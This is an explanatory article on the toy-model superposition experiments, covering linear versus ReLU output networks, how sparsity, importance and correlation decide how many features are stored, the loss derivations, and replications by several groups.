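# Superposition in linear and ReLU toy models: the roles of nonlinearity and sparsity

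## The experiment: two networks that differ only in a final ReLU

Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, an Anthropic-led study, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained two small networks to see when this happens. Each network had to compress a list of features into a shorter list of numbers and then rebuild the original. One network was linear. The other was identical except for a ReLU on its output, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The linear network kept only as many features as the shorter list had entries. The ReLU network kept more, but only when the features were rarely active.

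### Neurons, features and directions

Each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers, one from each neuron, which is also a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. It would be easier to work out what a trained network has learned if every neuron responded to one recognizable property of the input, such as the color red or a dog's snout. Some neurons do, but others, called polysemantic neurons, respond to several things with no evident connection. A well-known example in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

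One explanation is that each feature, meaning an independent property of the input, has a direction in the layer's space, which may or may not line up with a neuron. When several features are active, the layer's output is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside language models, gave early support to this idea because the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to "queen". Directions are also convenient because a neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out any direction in a single step.

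A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, and a real network could probably use far more features than that. A language model, for example, might benefit from a feature for every person ever mentioned in writing. The number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the dimension if they need only be nearly perpendicular. But these directions overlap, which causes interference, the false signal that one active feature adds to the reading of another. Whether ordinary training would ever produce such overlapping features was an open question in 2022, and Elhage and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had unambiguously shown that it does.

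Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, because features that outnumber the neurons cannot each have their own. But polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the example of two features on perpendicular directions at 45° to the neurons. Both neurons respond to both features, yet the directions do not overlap and a rotation restores the original values. The survey therefore defines superposition in terms of directions, which must overlap while still allowing some decoder (a map that reads feature values back from the hidden vector) to recover each feature to a stated accuracy.

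The original examples of superposition are disputed. Cammarata, who helped find the circuit that first illustrated the idea, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that superposition was the wrong explanation for the hard-to-interpret neurons of InceptionV1, the image model on which much of the early work relied. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. The idea that features are directions is also disputed. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found a single vector that steers a language model toward four different tasks when added at four different strengths, which is hard to reconcile with one direction representing one concept. Neither objection applies to the toy experiment, where the experimenters choose the features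 and can inspect every direction after training.

### Inputs, networks and loss

The input is a vector x with n entries, and each entry x_i is one feature. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A feature is therefore active with probability p = 1 − S. Elhage and colleagues gave all features the same S and drew them independently. They call the uniform distribution an arbitrary choice and note that an exponential or power-law distribution would be just as natural.

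Sparsity is the most important assumption here, and it has a basis in real data. Most positions in a photograph contain no horizontal edge, and most words in a text have nothing to do with Martin Luther King. As in real networks, the setup also has more features than neurons, and some features matter more than others to the task.

Both networks begin by compressing x into a hidden vector h with m entries, where m is smaller than n:

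h = Wx

W is a matrix with m rows and n columns. Its column W_i is the direction of feature i in the hidden space, so h is exactly the sum of directions described above. The networks then rebuild the input. Writing y for the reconstruction, the linear model computes

y = W^T h + b

and the ReLU output model computes

y = ReLU(W^T h + b)

where W^T is the transpose of W and b is a bias, a constant that the network learns for each output. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error, with each feature's error weighted by its importance I_i:

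L = Σ_i I_i (x_i − y_i)², summed over the inputs.

Multiplying out the linear output for a single feature shows where interference enters:

y_i = ‖W_i‖² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i · W_j) x_j + b_i

The first term is the feature's own signal, which is reproduced at full strength when W_i has length one. The middle term is the interference. It is zero when W_i is perpendicular to every other feature's direction, or when all the features whose directions overlap with W_i are zero. The second network applies the ReLU to this whole sum.

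Reusing W in the decoder fixes which hidden direction belongs to each feature. If the decoder had its own weights, that direction could be either the one that writes the feature or the one that reads it. The transpose is also the exact inverse when W is a square matrix with perpendicular columns of length one. Here W has more columns than rows, so it cannot meet that condition, but Elhage and colleagues expected it to be close enough and found that the transpose worked. Reusing W can increase the error, however. For a linear readout of n evenly spread unit directions, Shi and colleagues show that the reused matrix gives n/m times the error of the best separate one, if the features are uncorrelated, have mean zero and share the same variance.

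The bias has two uses. If the network drops a feature, the best constant output for that feature is its average value, which is p/2 for these inputs, and the bias can supply it. In the ReLU model, a negative bias pushes small positive interference below zero, where the ReLU removes it.

One network ends in a ReLU because real networks apply some such nonlinear function whenever they compute with their features. The other, the linear model, is the baseline. It resembles principal component analysis (PCA), the standard statistical method that keeps the m directions along which the data vary most, and the usual intuition is that a linear model can't do better than PCA.

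### How to read the plots

Elhage and colleagues display the trained networks mainly through the matrix W^T W, which has one row and one column per feature. The entry in row i and column j is W_i · W_j. Diagonal entries show how strongly each feature contributes to its own output, and off-diagonal entries show the overlaps that cause interference. Plotting W itself would be less useful, because rotating the hidden space changes W but leaves W^T W and the network's behavior the same.

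When a network has no superposition and its features are ordered by importance, the top left corner of its grid is an identity matrix and the rest is zero. The bias is zero for features that pass through and equals the feature's average value for each one the network drops.

A second kind of plot has a bar for each feature, whose length is the norm of the feature's direction, ‖W_i‖. A norm near one means the network represents the feature, and zero means it does not. The bar's color shows how much the feature shares its dimension with others, measured by projecting every other feature's direction onto that of feature i and summing the squares. This sum is zero for a feature with a dimension to itself. At one or above, some group of other features can activate W_i as strongly as feature i does. In an antipodal pair, two features are stored in one dimension as exactly opposite directions, and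 if both have norm one, the sum for each is one. Because of the squaring, the color does not distinguish negative overlap from positive overlap. The grid does show the sign, which matters a great deal once the network has a ReLU.

### What the networks kept

The main run has n = 20 features and m = 5 hidden dimensions, with importance I_i = 0.7^i. Each feature is 70% as important as the one before it, and the last is about a thousandth as important as the first. The activation probability p ranges from 1 down to 0.001. At p = 1 all twenty features are active on every input, at p = 0.1 an average of two are, and at p = 0.001 about 98% of inputs have no active features.

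The linear model kept the five most important features and dropped the other fifteen. With good enough optimization, its solution does not depend on sparsity, for reasons given in the next section. Elhage and colleagues compare this to learning the top principal components. The comparison is loose in one respect, since all twenty features vary equally and the importance weights determine their order.

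On dense inputs, the ReLU output model also represented five features in five perpendicular directions. As the inputs became sparser, it represented more features. The less important features went into superposition first, in antipodal pairs, while the most important kept their own dimensions. As sparsity increased further, more important features also began to share dimensions, and other arrangements replaced the pairs. On the sparsest inputs, every represented feature shared its dimensions with others, some of the overlaps were positive, and the model had negative biases.

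Sparse data did not increase the number of features the linear model represented, and adding the ReLU did not increase it when the data were dense. In this setup, then, neither sparsity nor the ReLU was enough alone to produce superposition. Counting features tests this better than comparing losses, because changing S also changes the task, and a low loss is easy to reach when inputs are nearly all zero. The web page *Toy Model of Superposition* offers the same run in interactive form, and its three presets are enough to show the result: linear with p = 0.001, ReLU with p = 1, and ReLU with p = 0.001.

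Elhage and colleagues also ran a larger version with 80 features and 20 hidden dimensions, again four features per dimension, with importance falling more slowly, as 0.9^i. They describe the result as essentially a rescaled version of the same picture.

A smaller one, with five features of unequal importance in two dimensions, is easier to picture because one can draw each W_i as an arrow on a flat page. Elhage and colleagues show the ReLU model's solution at three levels of sparsity:

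- On dense inputs, the two most important features have perpendicular arrows and the other three have none.
- At 80% sparsity, when on average one of the five features is active, the four most important form two antipodal pairs. The fifth is still missing.
- At 90% sparsity all five are present, and their arrows point to the corners of a pentagon.

Unlike the pairs, the pentagon creates positive interference between features. In a regular pentagon of unit arrows, each arrow has an overlap of about −0.81 with the two farthest from it and about +0.31 with its two neighbors. When one feature is active, a ReLU removes its negative interference with the others, but the positive interference remains unless a negative bias cancels it.

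### Replications and the authors' caution

Elhage and colleagues invited outside researchers to comment, and several repeated the work. Kshitij Sachan reported that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had reproduced all the plots of these basic results, the phase diagrams (maps of how the network stores a feature at each sparsity and importance), and one plot on geometry. Tom McGrath of DeepMind repeated the basic experiments and the phase diagrams. He also solved the case of two features in one dimension exactly, leaving out the bias, and found a type of solution that Elhage and colleagues had not known was possible with uncorrelated features. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI obtained similar plots "with very little fuss" for the basic results and for parts of the later work on geometry and training dynamics. These three groups wrote their own code from the description in an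 early draft, so a bug in Anthropic's code is unlikely to explain the result.

Spencer Becker-Kahn of the Future of Humanity Institute independently replicated some of the key graphs. Marius Hobbhahn, a doctoral student at Tübingen, reproduced the basic results and repeated a later set of experiments that apply a ReLU to the hidden layer, with identical findings. A public code companion to *Toy Models of Superposition*, released in 2024, reproduces every plot in the paper. The network is still a standard object of study. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), for example, uses it with all importances equal.

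Replication shows that the toy networks behave as described, but not that large networks resemble them. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They guessed that superposition itself, and the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons, would probably carry over, but they were much more doubtful about the geometric arrangements and the training dynamics. InceptionV1 gave some indirect support for the first guess, because its share of polysemantic neurons rises with depth, as the toy model would predict if the features of later layers are rarer. However, Cammarata now attributes the state of those later layers to flaws in the architecture, so the support is weaker than it looked in 2022.

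## Why the linear model keeps only as many features as it has dimensions

The squared error of a linear map depends on its inputs only through their means and covariances, where a covariance measures how strongly two features vary together. When the features are independent, any two have zero covariance at every sparsity, and the bias accounts for the means. Sparsity can then change only the variance of each feature, which multiplies the whole loss, so sparsity doesn't affect which features the linear model keeps.

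### The loss as a sum of two terms

For any fixed W, the best bias makes the average output equal the average input:

b_i = p/2 − Σ_j (W_i · W_j) p/2

The error on feature i then depends only on how far the inputs are from their averages:

x_i − y_i = (1 − ‖W_i‖²)(x_i − p/2) − Σ_{j≠i} (W_i · W_j)(x_j − p/2)

Because the features are independent, the cross terms average to zero when this is squared, and every squared deviation contributes the same variance v. Adding up the features with their importances gives

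L = v [ Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_i · W_j)² ], with v = p/3 − p²/4

The variance is the average of x_i², which is p/3, minus the square of the average, p²/4.

*Toy Models of Superposition* calls the first sum feature benefit and the second interference. The first shrinks as the network represents more features at full length, and the second grows as their directions overlap. The formula adapts a result from *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013), a study of how linear networks learn. The network in that study has separate encoder and decoder weights. One part of its loss pulls the encoder and decoder directions of the same pattern together, and the other pushes the directions of different patterns apart. Elhage and colleagues reused the encoder weights in the decoder, added the importances and kept Saxe's assumption of Gaussian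 inputs. The derivation above does not need that assumption, so the formula also holds for the sparse inputs of the experiment.

The variance v falls from 1/12 at p = 1 to about 1/3,000 at p = 0.001. Both terms shrink by the same factor, so the best W does not change. The gradients also shrink, so plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate would need roughly 250 times as many steps at p = 0.001 as at p = 1. This may be one reason the result requires good enough optimization.

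### Why an extra feature costs more than it gains

Suppose the linear model stores its five most important features in five perpendicular directions of length one, and we give the sixth feature a short direction of length ε. This reduces the sixth feature's own term in the loss by about 2 I_6 ε². But the first five directions span the hidden space, so the new direction's squared overlaps with them add up to ε². Each overlap causes two errors, one in the older feature's output and one in the sixth's. Together, these errors add at least (I_5 + I_6) ε² to the loss.

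The increase in loss is larger than the reduction whenever I_5 is larger than I_6. With the importances of the main run, where I_6 = 0.7 I_5, the reduction is 1.4 and the increase is at least 1.7, in units of I_5 ε². Making the inputs sparser multiplies both numbers by the same factor.

This argument only covers small changes to one solution. A general proof uses the Eckart–Young theorem, which says that the best approximation to a matrix by one of rank m keeps its m largest singular values. Let D be the diagonal matrix of importances. The loss is then

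L = v ‖√D − √D WᵀW‖²

where the double bars mean the sum of the squared entries. W has only m rows, so √D WᵀW has rank at most m. The singular values of √D are the square roots of the importances, so no choice of W can bring the loss below v(I_{m+1} + … + I_n), with the features in order of importance. The network reaches this bound by giving the top m features perpendicular directions of length one and the others no direction at all. If I_m is strictly larger than I_{m+1}, every optimal W has this form, and the solutions differ only by a rotation or reflection of the hidden space.

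In the main run, the fifteen dropped features carry about 16.7% of the total importance, so the linear model leaves that share of the importance-weighted variance unexplained at both p = 1 and p = 0.001. In the larger version with 80 features, the share is about 12.1%.

The bound would also hold if the decoder had its own weights, because the proof uses only the rank of the map from input to output. However, the directions of the m kept features could then overlap. As *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) explains, multiplying the encoder by any invertible matrix and the decoder by its inverse does not change the output. Such a network therefore learns the space spanned by the top principal components but not the individual components.

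Drawing on earlier work, Saxe and colleagues show that training should not get stuck on a worse set of features in networks with separate decoder weights. Each choice of m patterns gives a family of solutions where the gradient is zero, so there are 15,504 families for 20 patterns and 5 dimensions. All are unstable except the one with the m strongest patterns. The toy model reuses its encoder weights in the decoder, so this result does not automatically apply to it, but the trained linear network did end up with the top five features.

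### Equal importances and the definition of superposition

When all importances are equal, the Eckart–Young theorem no longer gives a unique solution. Any W for which WᵀW is a projection onto an m-dimensional space gives the same loss, v(n − m), and many of these, including the pentagon from the previous section, have overlapping directions. The table gives the two terms of the loss, in units of v, for five features in two dimensions with I_i = 1.

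| Arrangement | Feature benefit term | Interference term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two perpendicular directions, three features dropped | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Pentagon with directions of length 1 | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Pentagon with directions of length 0.63 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 3 |

The full-length pentagon is much worse than dropping three features, and shrinking it only matches dropping them. *Toy Models of Superposition* states in a footnote that superposition is "never optimal in a linear model", which is slightly too strong for this case if overlapping directions count as superposition.

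The shrunken pentagon does not recover five features in any useful sense. A standard measure of recovery is R², the share of a feature's variance that the reconstruction explains:

R_i² = 1 − E[(x_i − y_i)²] / Var(x_i)

In the shrunken pentagon every feature has an R² of 0.4, for a total of 2. With two perpendicular directions the total is also 2, but two features have an R² of 1 and the rest have 0. In general, if the features are uncorrelated, their R² values under any linear decoder add up to at most m, however the network divides the total among them. Two features that share one dimension equally can therefore have an R² of at most 1/2 each, which is the limit Shi and colleagues report. Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) note in *The Persian Rug* that the linear model's loss on identical independent features falls in a straight line as the hidden layer widens. This happens because each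 new dimension explains exactly one more feature's worth of variance.

The limit applies to error relative to each feature's variance. If a fixed absolute error is acceptable and few features are active at once, a linear decoder can read far more features than there are dimensions.

Whether the shrunken pentagon counts as superposition depends on the definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* says that a linear representation exhibits superposition if WᵀW is not invertible. But this matrix is never invertible in the toy networks, because it has n rows and a rank of at most m. Even a linear model that keeps five features in perpendicular directions and drops fifteen meets the criterion.

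*Emergent phases of superposition* instead counts the represented features with a participation ratio of the lengths ‖W_i‖, and superposition requires this count to exceed m. Features of nearly zero length add almost nothing to the count, so it handles dropped features correctly. But the count for the shrunken pentagon is five, because all five lengths are equal, even though the linear model recovers none of the five features well.

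Shi and colleagues use a definition based on overlap and recovery, which avoids both problems. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. It requires a single decoder to recover every feature in the set with an R² of at least 1 − ε, for a chosen tolerance ε.

The decoder can be any function, so the same W may satisfy the definition with a nonlinear decoder but not with a linear one. With a linear decoder, five uncorrelated features in two dimensions fail for any tolerance below 0.6, since their R² values cannot all exceed 0.4. The two conditions do not require more features than dimensions, so Shi and colleagues also require more than one recoverable feature per dimension. They also measure how much a code improves on the best code with perpendicular directions. With a linear decoder and uncorrelated, equally important features, this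 improvement is never positive.

### What changes when features are correlated

In real data many features occur together, which raises the limit on linear recovery. The R² values under a linear decoder can add up to as much as the sum of the m largest eigenvalues of the features' correlation matrix. If the features are uncorrelated, every eigenvalue is one and the sum is m. Correlation makes some eigenvalues larger and others smaller, so the m largest can add up to much more than m. If the covariance matrix has rank m or less, a linear decoder can recover all n features exactly.

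Elhage and colleagues tested correlated features in the ReLU output model, but in a setting far from this extreme. They used six features in three pairs and two hidden dimensions. The two features in a pair were always active together, though their values were drawn separately. On very sparse inputs, with p up to about 0.05, the six directions formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. The pairs merged one at a time as the inputs became denser, with one pair merged for p between about 0.05 and 0.15 and all three merged by about 0.25. Above p = 0.5 the solution was equivalent to PCA.

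A merged pair shares one direction, which stores the sum of the two features and loses their difference. The correlation within a pair falls from 0.75 on very sparse inputs to 0.6 at p = 0.5, so the pairs merged because the inputs became denser, not because the correlation rose. Over that range, the lost difference accounts for 12.5% to 20% of a pair's variance. The linear limit for the six features is about 3.5 on very sparse inputs, compared with 2 if they were uncorrelated, which is still too low to recover all six well. Elhage and colleagues concluded that PCA and superposition are complementary strategies, and that correlation favors PCA and sparsity favors superposition.

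Prieto and colleagues argue that the two can coincide. If the covariance has low enough rank, PCA itself stores more features than dimensions in overlapping directions, and a linear decoder reads them back. They call this linear superposition. Its mechanism follows from the expression for a single output. With all values measured from their averages, perfect reconstruction requires

Σ_{j≠i} (W_i · W_j) x_j = (1 − ‖W_i‖²) x_i

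The left side is the interference, which supplies exactly the part of x_i that the feature's own direction leaves out, rather than adding a false signal. With twelve features spaced evenly around a circle in two dimensions, each feature would contribute one sixth of its own reconstruction, and the other eleven would contribute the remaining five sixths.

Their first experiment uses twelve binary features representing the months. Each input has a randomly chosen time of year, and months close to that time are likely to be active. The linear model arranged the features according to the top principal components, which place the months in a circle. The ReLU model's arrangement was similar when m was below 6. From m = 6 to m = 10, it placed months that rarely occur together in antipodal pairs, which require six dimensions for twelve features. At m = 12, every feature had its own dimension.

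This experiment shows how the features are arranged more clearly than it shows that they can be recovered accurately. The twelve features are drawn independently once the time of year is fixed, so their covariance is only approximately low-rank. With the default settings in the paper's appendix, the independent draws account for about a third of each feature's variance, and the best linear decoder from two dimensions would explain only about 65% of the total variance.

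### Correlated words in real text

For a more realistic test, Prieto and colleagues used text from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each feature is one of the 10,000 most frequent words left after removing common function words, and it is active if the word appears anywhere in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs. They trained the ReLU output model on about 1.6 million such blocks.

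With 200 hidden dimensions, the directions of related words, such as sports terms or proper names, formed clusters. The months again formed a circle, with "Christmas" close to December. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98 even though no two of them had perpendicular directions, so they meet the definition of linear superposition. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) separately derive the same circle for word embeddings from the fact that how often two months occur together depends only on the time between them. The circle remains even when every sentence that mentions two months is removed, which they attribute to an underlying variable that also affects other words.

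The clusters became weaker at 800 dimensions but returned when training included weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. If a model stores n features at full length and relies on the ReLU to remove interference, the features' squared lengths add up to about n, compared with only m if it projects onto m principal components. For 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the second total is fifty times smaller, so weight decay favors the projection even in a network that has a ReLU.

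Many words depended on both mechanisms. When "Christmas" was the only active word, the network reconstructed it at 0.2 instead of 1. In 81% of the validation blocks that contained it, interference from other words such as "December" brought the reconstruction closer to 1. When those words appeared without "Christmas", the negative bias and the ReLU removed the false signal.

The proof for the linear model assumes uncorrelated features, so these results do not contradict it. They do refute the broader claim that a linear model can never recover more features than it has dimensions, and they show that interference is not always noise. But the model can recover the extra features because the data are redundant, since features whose covariance has rank m vary in only m independent ways. Real text does not seem redundant enough for linear recovery to replace the ReLU. In a network with 800 dimensions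 and a recovery threshold of 0.5, Prieto and colleagues found 522 words in linear superposition, fewer than the number of dimensions. Another 4,073 words required a nonlinear decoder.

Relying on correlations also makes unusual inputs harder to reconstruct. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) gives the example of "Christmas in July", where the words that normally help reconstruct "Christmas" are missing. Prieto and colleagues observed this in their network, which reconstructed "Christmas" more weakly when it appeared in an unfamiliar context.

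## How a ReLU and sparse inputs together make room for more features

In the linear model, the benefit of storing an extra feature and the interference it causes shrink by the same factor as the inputs become sparser, so sparsity never makes the feature worth storing. A ReLU can remove the interference completely when only one of two overlapping features is active, leaving interference only when both are active. If each feature is active with probability p, the chance of both being active falls as p², while the benefit falls only as p, so the benefit is larger than the interference when p is small enough.

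### Splitting the loss by the number of active features

*Toy Models of Superposition* makes this argument by grouping the inputs according to how many features are active:

L = Sⁿ L_0 + p Sⁿ⁻¹ L_1 + p² Sⁿ⁻² L_2 + … + pⁿ L_n

L_k is the sum of the average losses for every possible choice of k active features. In the main run's sparsest setting, about 2% of inputs have any active features, and fewer than 0.02% have two or more.

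On an empty input the correct output is zero, and the ReLU returns zero unless a bias is positive. L_0 is therefore only a penalty on positive biases. The loss with one active feature is

L_1 = Σ_i I_i ∫ (x_i − ReLU(‖W_i‖² x_i + b_i))² dx_i + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ∫ ReLU((W_i · W_j) x_i + b_j)² dx_i

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The first sum is the error on the active feature, and the second is the false signal in the outputs of the inactive ones. They correspond to the feature benefit and interference terms of the linear loss. If W_i · W_j is negative and b_j is not positive, the ReLU receives a negative number and returns zero, which is the correct value for an inactive feature. Negative interference is then free, whereas in the linear model it costs as much as positive interference of the same size.

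All the interference in L_1 appears in the outputs of inactive features. A loss that scored only the active feature would not penalize this interference, so the need for a ReLU depends partly on the loss.

When two or more features are active, their false signals can add up in a third output, and they can distort each other's values. The ReLU can't fix these problems. L_1 may still be a useful guide at p = 0.1, even though about 61% of inputs in the main run have at least two active features, because features only interfere if their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks often arrange features in small groups, with overlap only between features in the same group. When one member of an antipodal pair is active, for example, the other is also active with probability p, however many features the network stores elsewhere.

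### Two features in one dimension

The smallest example has two equally important features and one hidden dimension. The network can keep one feature and output the average value of the other. The resulting loss is the variance of the dropped feature, p/3 − p²/4, with or without a ReLU.

Alternatively, it can store both features as an antipodal pair, W = [1, −1]. The hidden value is then x_1 − x_2, and with a ReLU and no bias the outputs are

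y_1 = ReLU(x_1 − x_2) and y_2 = ReLU(x_2 − x_1)

If only the first feature is active, y_1 is exactly x_1, and the ReLU turns the −x_1 in the second output into zero. If both are active, the larger value is reduced by the smaller one and the smaller value becomes zero, so both errors equal the smaller value. The average square of the smaller of two uniform values is 1/6, so the two squared errors add up to 1/3 on average when both features are active. This happens with probability p², so the expected total squared error is p²/3.

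| Code | Loss | p = 0.1 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one feature | p/3 − p²/4 | 0.0308 | 0.083 |
| Antipodal pair, ReLU, no bias | p²/3 | 0.0033 | 0.333 |
| Antipodal pair, no ReLU, best bias | 2p/3 − p²/2 | 0.0617 | 0.167 |
| The same, with weights shrunk to ±0.71 | p/3 − p²/4 | 0.0308 | 0.083 |

The antipodal pair has a lower loss than keeping one feature only when the network has a ReLU and the inputs are sparse. With a ReLU, the pair has about a ninth of the loss of keeping one feature at p = 0.1, the same loss at p = 4/7, and four times the loss at p = 1. A network with dense inputs can improve the pair by shrinking its weights and adding a positive bias, but this only lowers the loss to 0.083, the same as keeping one feature, as in the last row. Without the ReLU, the pair never has a lower loss than keeping one feature, however sparse the inputs are.

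With any linear decoder, each feature's R² is at most 1/2 at every p. With the ReLU, R² is 1 − 2p/(4 − 3p), which is about 0.95 at p = 0.1 and falls to 1/2 at p = 4/7.

Shi and colleagues analyze the same code with features that are either 0 or 1. With a ReLU, the code explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, and the pair's total loss is 2p². They find that the code has a lower loss than keeping only one feature when p is below 1/2, but their baseline outputs zero for the dropped feature. If the baseline can output that feature's average value instead, as a network with a bias can, the threshold falls to 1/3.

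### Positive interference and the negative bias

In m dimensions, at most 2m directions can have no positive overlap with one another, and antipodal pairs reach this limit. If a network represents more than two features per dimension, some positive interference is unavoidable, and negative biases become useful.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) derives an exact formula for the loss of a model with biases when every input has exactly one active feature. The formula shows how much a bias helps when five features form a pentagon in two dimensions. With directions of length one and no biases, a linear output would have an average loss of 0.5. The ReLU removes the negative interference, which lowers the loss to 0.064. The best choice of length and bias, about 1.17 and −0.28, lowers it to 0.016.

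At these settings, an active feature with value x comes out as ReLU(1.37x − 0.28), and each of its two neighbors receives a false signal of ReLU(0.42x − 0.28). The bias removes the false signal completely when x is below about 0.67 and leaves at most 0.14 otherwise. The bias also distorts the real signal. The longer directions compensate for this when the signal is strong, so a value of 1 comes out as 1.09, but a value of 0.5 comes out as 0.4, and values below about 0.2 disappear.

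Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and found that the number of dimensions per feature stayed near 1/2, the value for antipodal pairs, over a wide range of sparsity. Individual features also clustered at other fractions, including 2/3 for triangles and 2/5 for pentagons. A triangle has only negative overlaps, which the ReLU removes, so it reproduces any single active feature exactly. But three equally active features cancel out and look the same as an empty input. Chen and colleagues proved that in two dimensions, the gradient of the loss is zero at regular polygons with four to eight corners. For six features, their formula gives a loss of 0.194 for two perpendicular directions, 0.097 for two antipodal pairs, 0.062 for a pentagon and 0.048 for a hexagon, with the best bias for each dropped feature. Training sometimes paused at one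 polygon before the loss dropped suddenly and another polygon replaced it.

### Three fates of a feature

The main run changes many features at once, so it is hard to see what determines how any one of them is represented. Elhage and colleagues therefore returned to two features in one dimension. They kept the first feature's importance at 1 and varied the second's from 0.1 to 10 and p from 1 down to 0.01. For each combination, they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest.

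The network either ignored the second feature, stored it in superposition with the first, or gave it the only dimension and dropped the first. The boundaries between these regions were mostly sharp. A theoretical diagram comparing the losses of W = [1, 0], W = [0, 1] and W = [1, −1] showed the same regions. The best W at each point is the one with the lowest loss, so it changes abruptly where two of the loss curves cross. Elhage and colleagues call this a first-order phase change.

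The losses from the previous example imply that superposition beats both alternatives when the second feature's importance, I, is between 2p/(4 − 5p) and (4 − 5p)/(2p). At p = 0.5 this range is narrow, from 0.67 to 1.5. At p = 0.1 it runs from about 0.06 to 17.5, which covers every importance in the experiment. Above p = 4/7 the range is empty, and the network keeps only the more important feature.

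With three features in two dimensions, the extra feature can share a dimension with one of the others as an antipodal pair, or the other two can form the pair and leave the extra feature its own dimension. By the same comparison of losses, the extra feature should share when it is less important than the others and have its own dimension when it is more important. The trained networks again showed sharp changes between strategies. The theoretical diagram for this case leaves out the triangle, in which all three features overlap.

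The comparison of fixed codes is only approximate, because training can give a network any weights. In a comment published on *Toy Models of Superposition*, McGrath solves the two-feature case exactly, letting the weights vary but leaving out the biases. He treats the chance of a zero as a spike in the input distribution, and replaces the ReLU by integrating only over inputs that make its argument positive. The best weights shift smoothly with sparsity instead of staying at exactly 1 and −1. For two equally important features at p = 0.5, for example, the best antipodal weights are about ±1.05. McGrath uses this shift to explain a blurry area in the diagram where the three regions meet.

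McGrath found a fourth kind of solution, which occurs when the inputs are dense and both features are important. The best weights are then both close to 1/√2, so the two directions point the same way. The features merge like the correlated pairs in the previous section, although these two are independent.

The missing bias probably explains much of this result. For two equally important features, the merged code has a loss of p/3 − p²/4. Without a bias, the network can't output the dropped feature's average, so keeping only one feature has a higher loss of p/3. With a bias, keeping one feature has the same loss as the merged code when the features are equally important, and keeping the more important feature has a lower loss when they aren't.

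McGrath's solution also shows why training can give inconsistent results. Some settings have two separate minima, and gradient descent can reach the worse one from a larger range of starting weights.

### Does it have to be a ReLU, and is sparsity the right measure?

Other nonlinear functions also allow superposition, but they change when it occurs and what it looks like. In its replication, Redwood Research found that the phase diagrams "look quite different depending on the activation function".

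The group's own study, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, replaced the ReLU with a square, which makes the problem exactly solvable. The task is also different. The network has to compute one number, the weighted sum Σ_i a_i x_i², using fewer squaring neurons than there are features. For independent features with mean zero and variance one, the loss is

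(κ − 1) Σ_i (‖W_i‖² − a_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (W_i · W_j)²

where κ is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature. Kurtosis measures how much of a feature's variation comes from rare, large values, and it equals 3 for a normal distribution. The two sums again describe feature benefit and interference. Unlike in the linear model, sparsity changes the balance between them, because it raises κ, which increases the weight on the first sum and leaves the second unchanged.

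Scherlis and colleagues describe the solution in terms of capacity, the fraction of a dimension that each feature receives. If κ is at most 3, capacity has increasing returns, so each feature gets either a full dimension or nothing. Above 3, capacity has diminishing returns and features can share dimensions. Two features can both be in superposition only if their coefficients a_i differ by a factor of less than (κ − 1)/2. For sparse features with values spread uniformly around zero, κ is 9/(5p), so sharing is possible when p is below 0.6. At p = 0.1, the coefficients can differ by a factor of up to 8.5.

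Sparsity and long tails both raise kurtosis. A feature that follows a two-sided exponential distribution is never exactly zero, but its kurtosis is 6, so the quadratic model can use superposition without sparsity. A feature that is zero 60% of the time and otherwise 1 or −1 has a kurtosis of only 2.5, and the model never puts it in superposition.

The ReLU model depends on the distribution of values in a similar way. For any nonnegative features, the antipodal pair has a loss of twice the average square of the smaller value, while keeping only one feature has a loss equal to the variance of the dropped feature. The table shows when the pair has the lower loss and, for the quadratic model, when the kurtosis exceeds 3. The quadratic model uses versions of the same distributions that are symmetric around zero.

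| Values when active | ReLU: the pair beats keeping one feature | Square: kurtosis above 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same size | p < 1/3 | p < 1/3 |
| Uniform | p < 0.57 | p < 0.6 |
| Exponential | p < 1 | every p |

The close agreement may be partly coincidental because the tasks differ. But both columns show that superposition does not start at a single level of sparsity. With exponential values, which Elhage and colleagues considered as natural as uniform ones, the ReLU pair does better whenever the features have any chance of being zero.

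The arrangement of the features is less consistent across models. Scherlis and colleagues trained both their network and the original toy model with square, ReLU and GeLU activations (GeLU is a smooth relative of ReLU). Their network moved gradually from ignoring a feature to giving it a full dimension, and its superposed features formed one large overlapping group. The original toy model had a large region where a feature received almost exactly half a dimension, presumably in an antipodal pair. With six features in three dimensions, but not in five, it sometimes kept a feature in superposition even when that feature was orders of magnitude more important than the rest.

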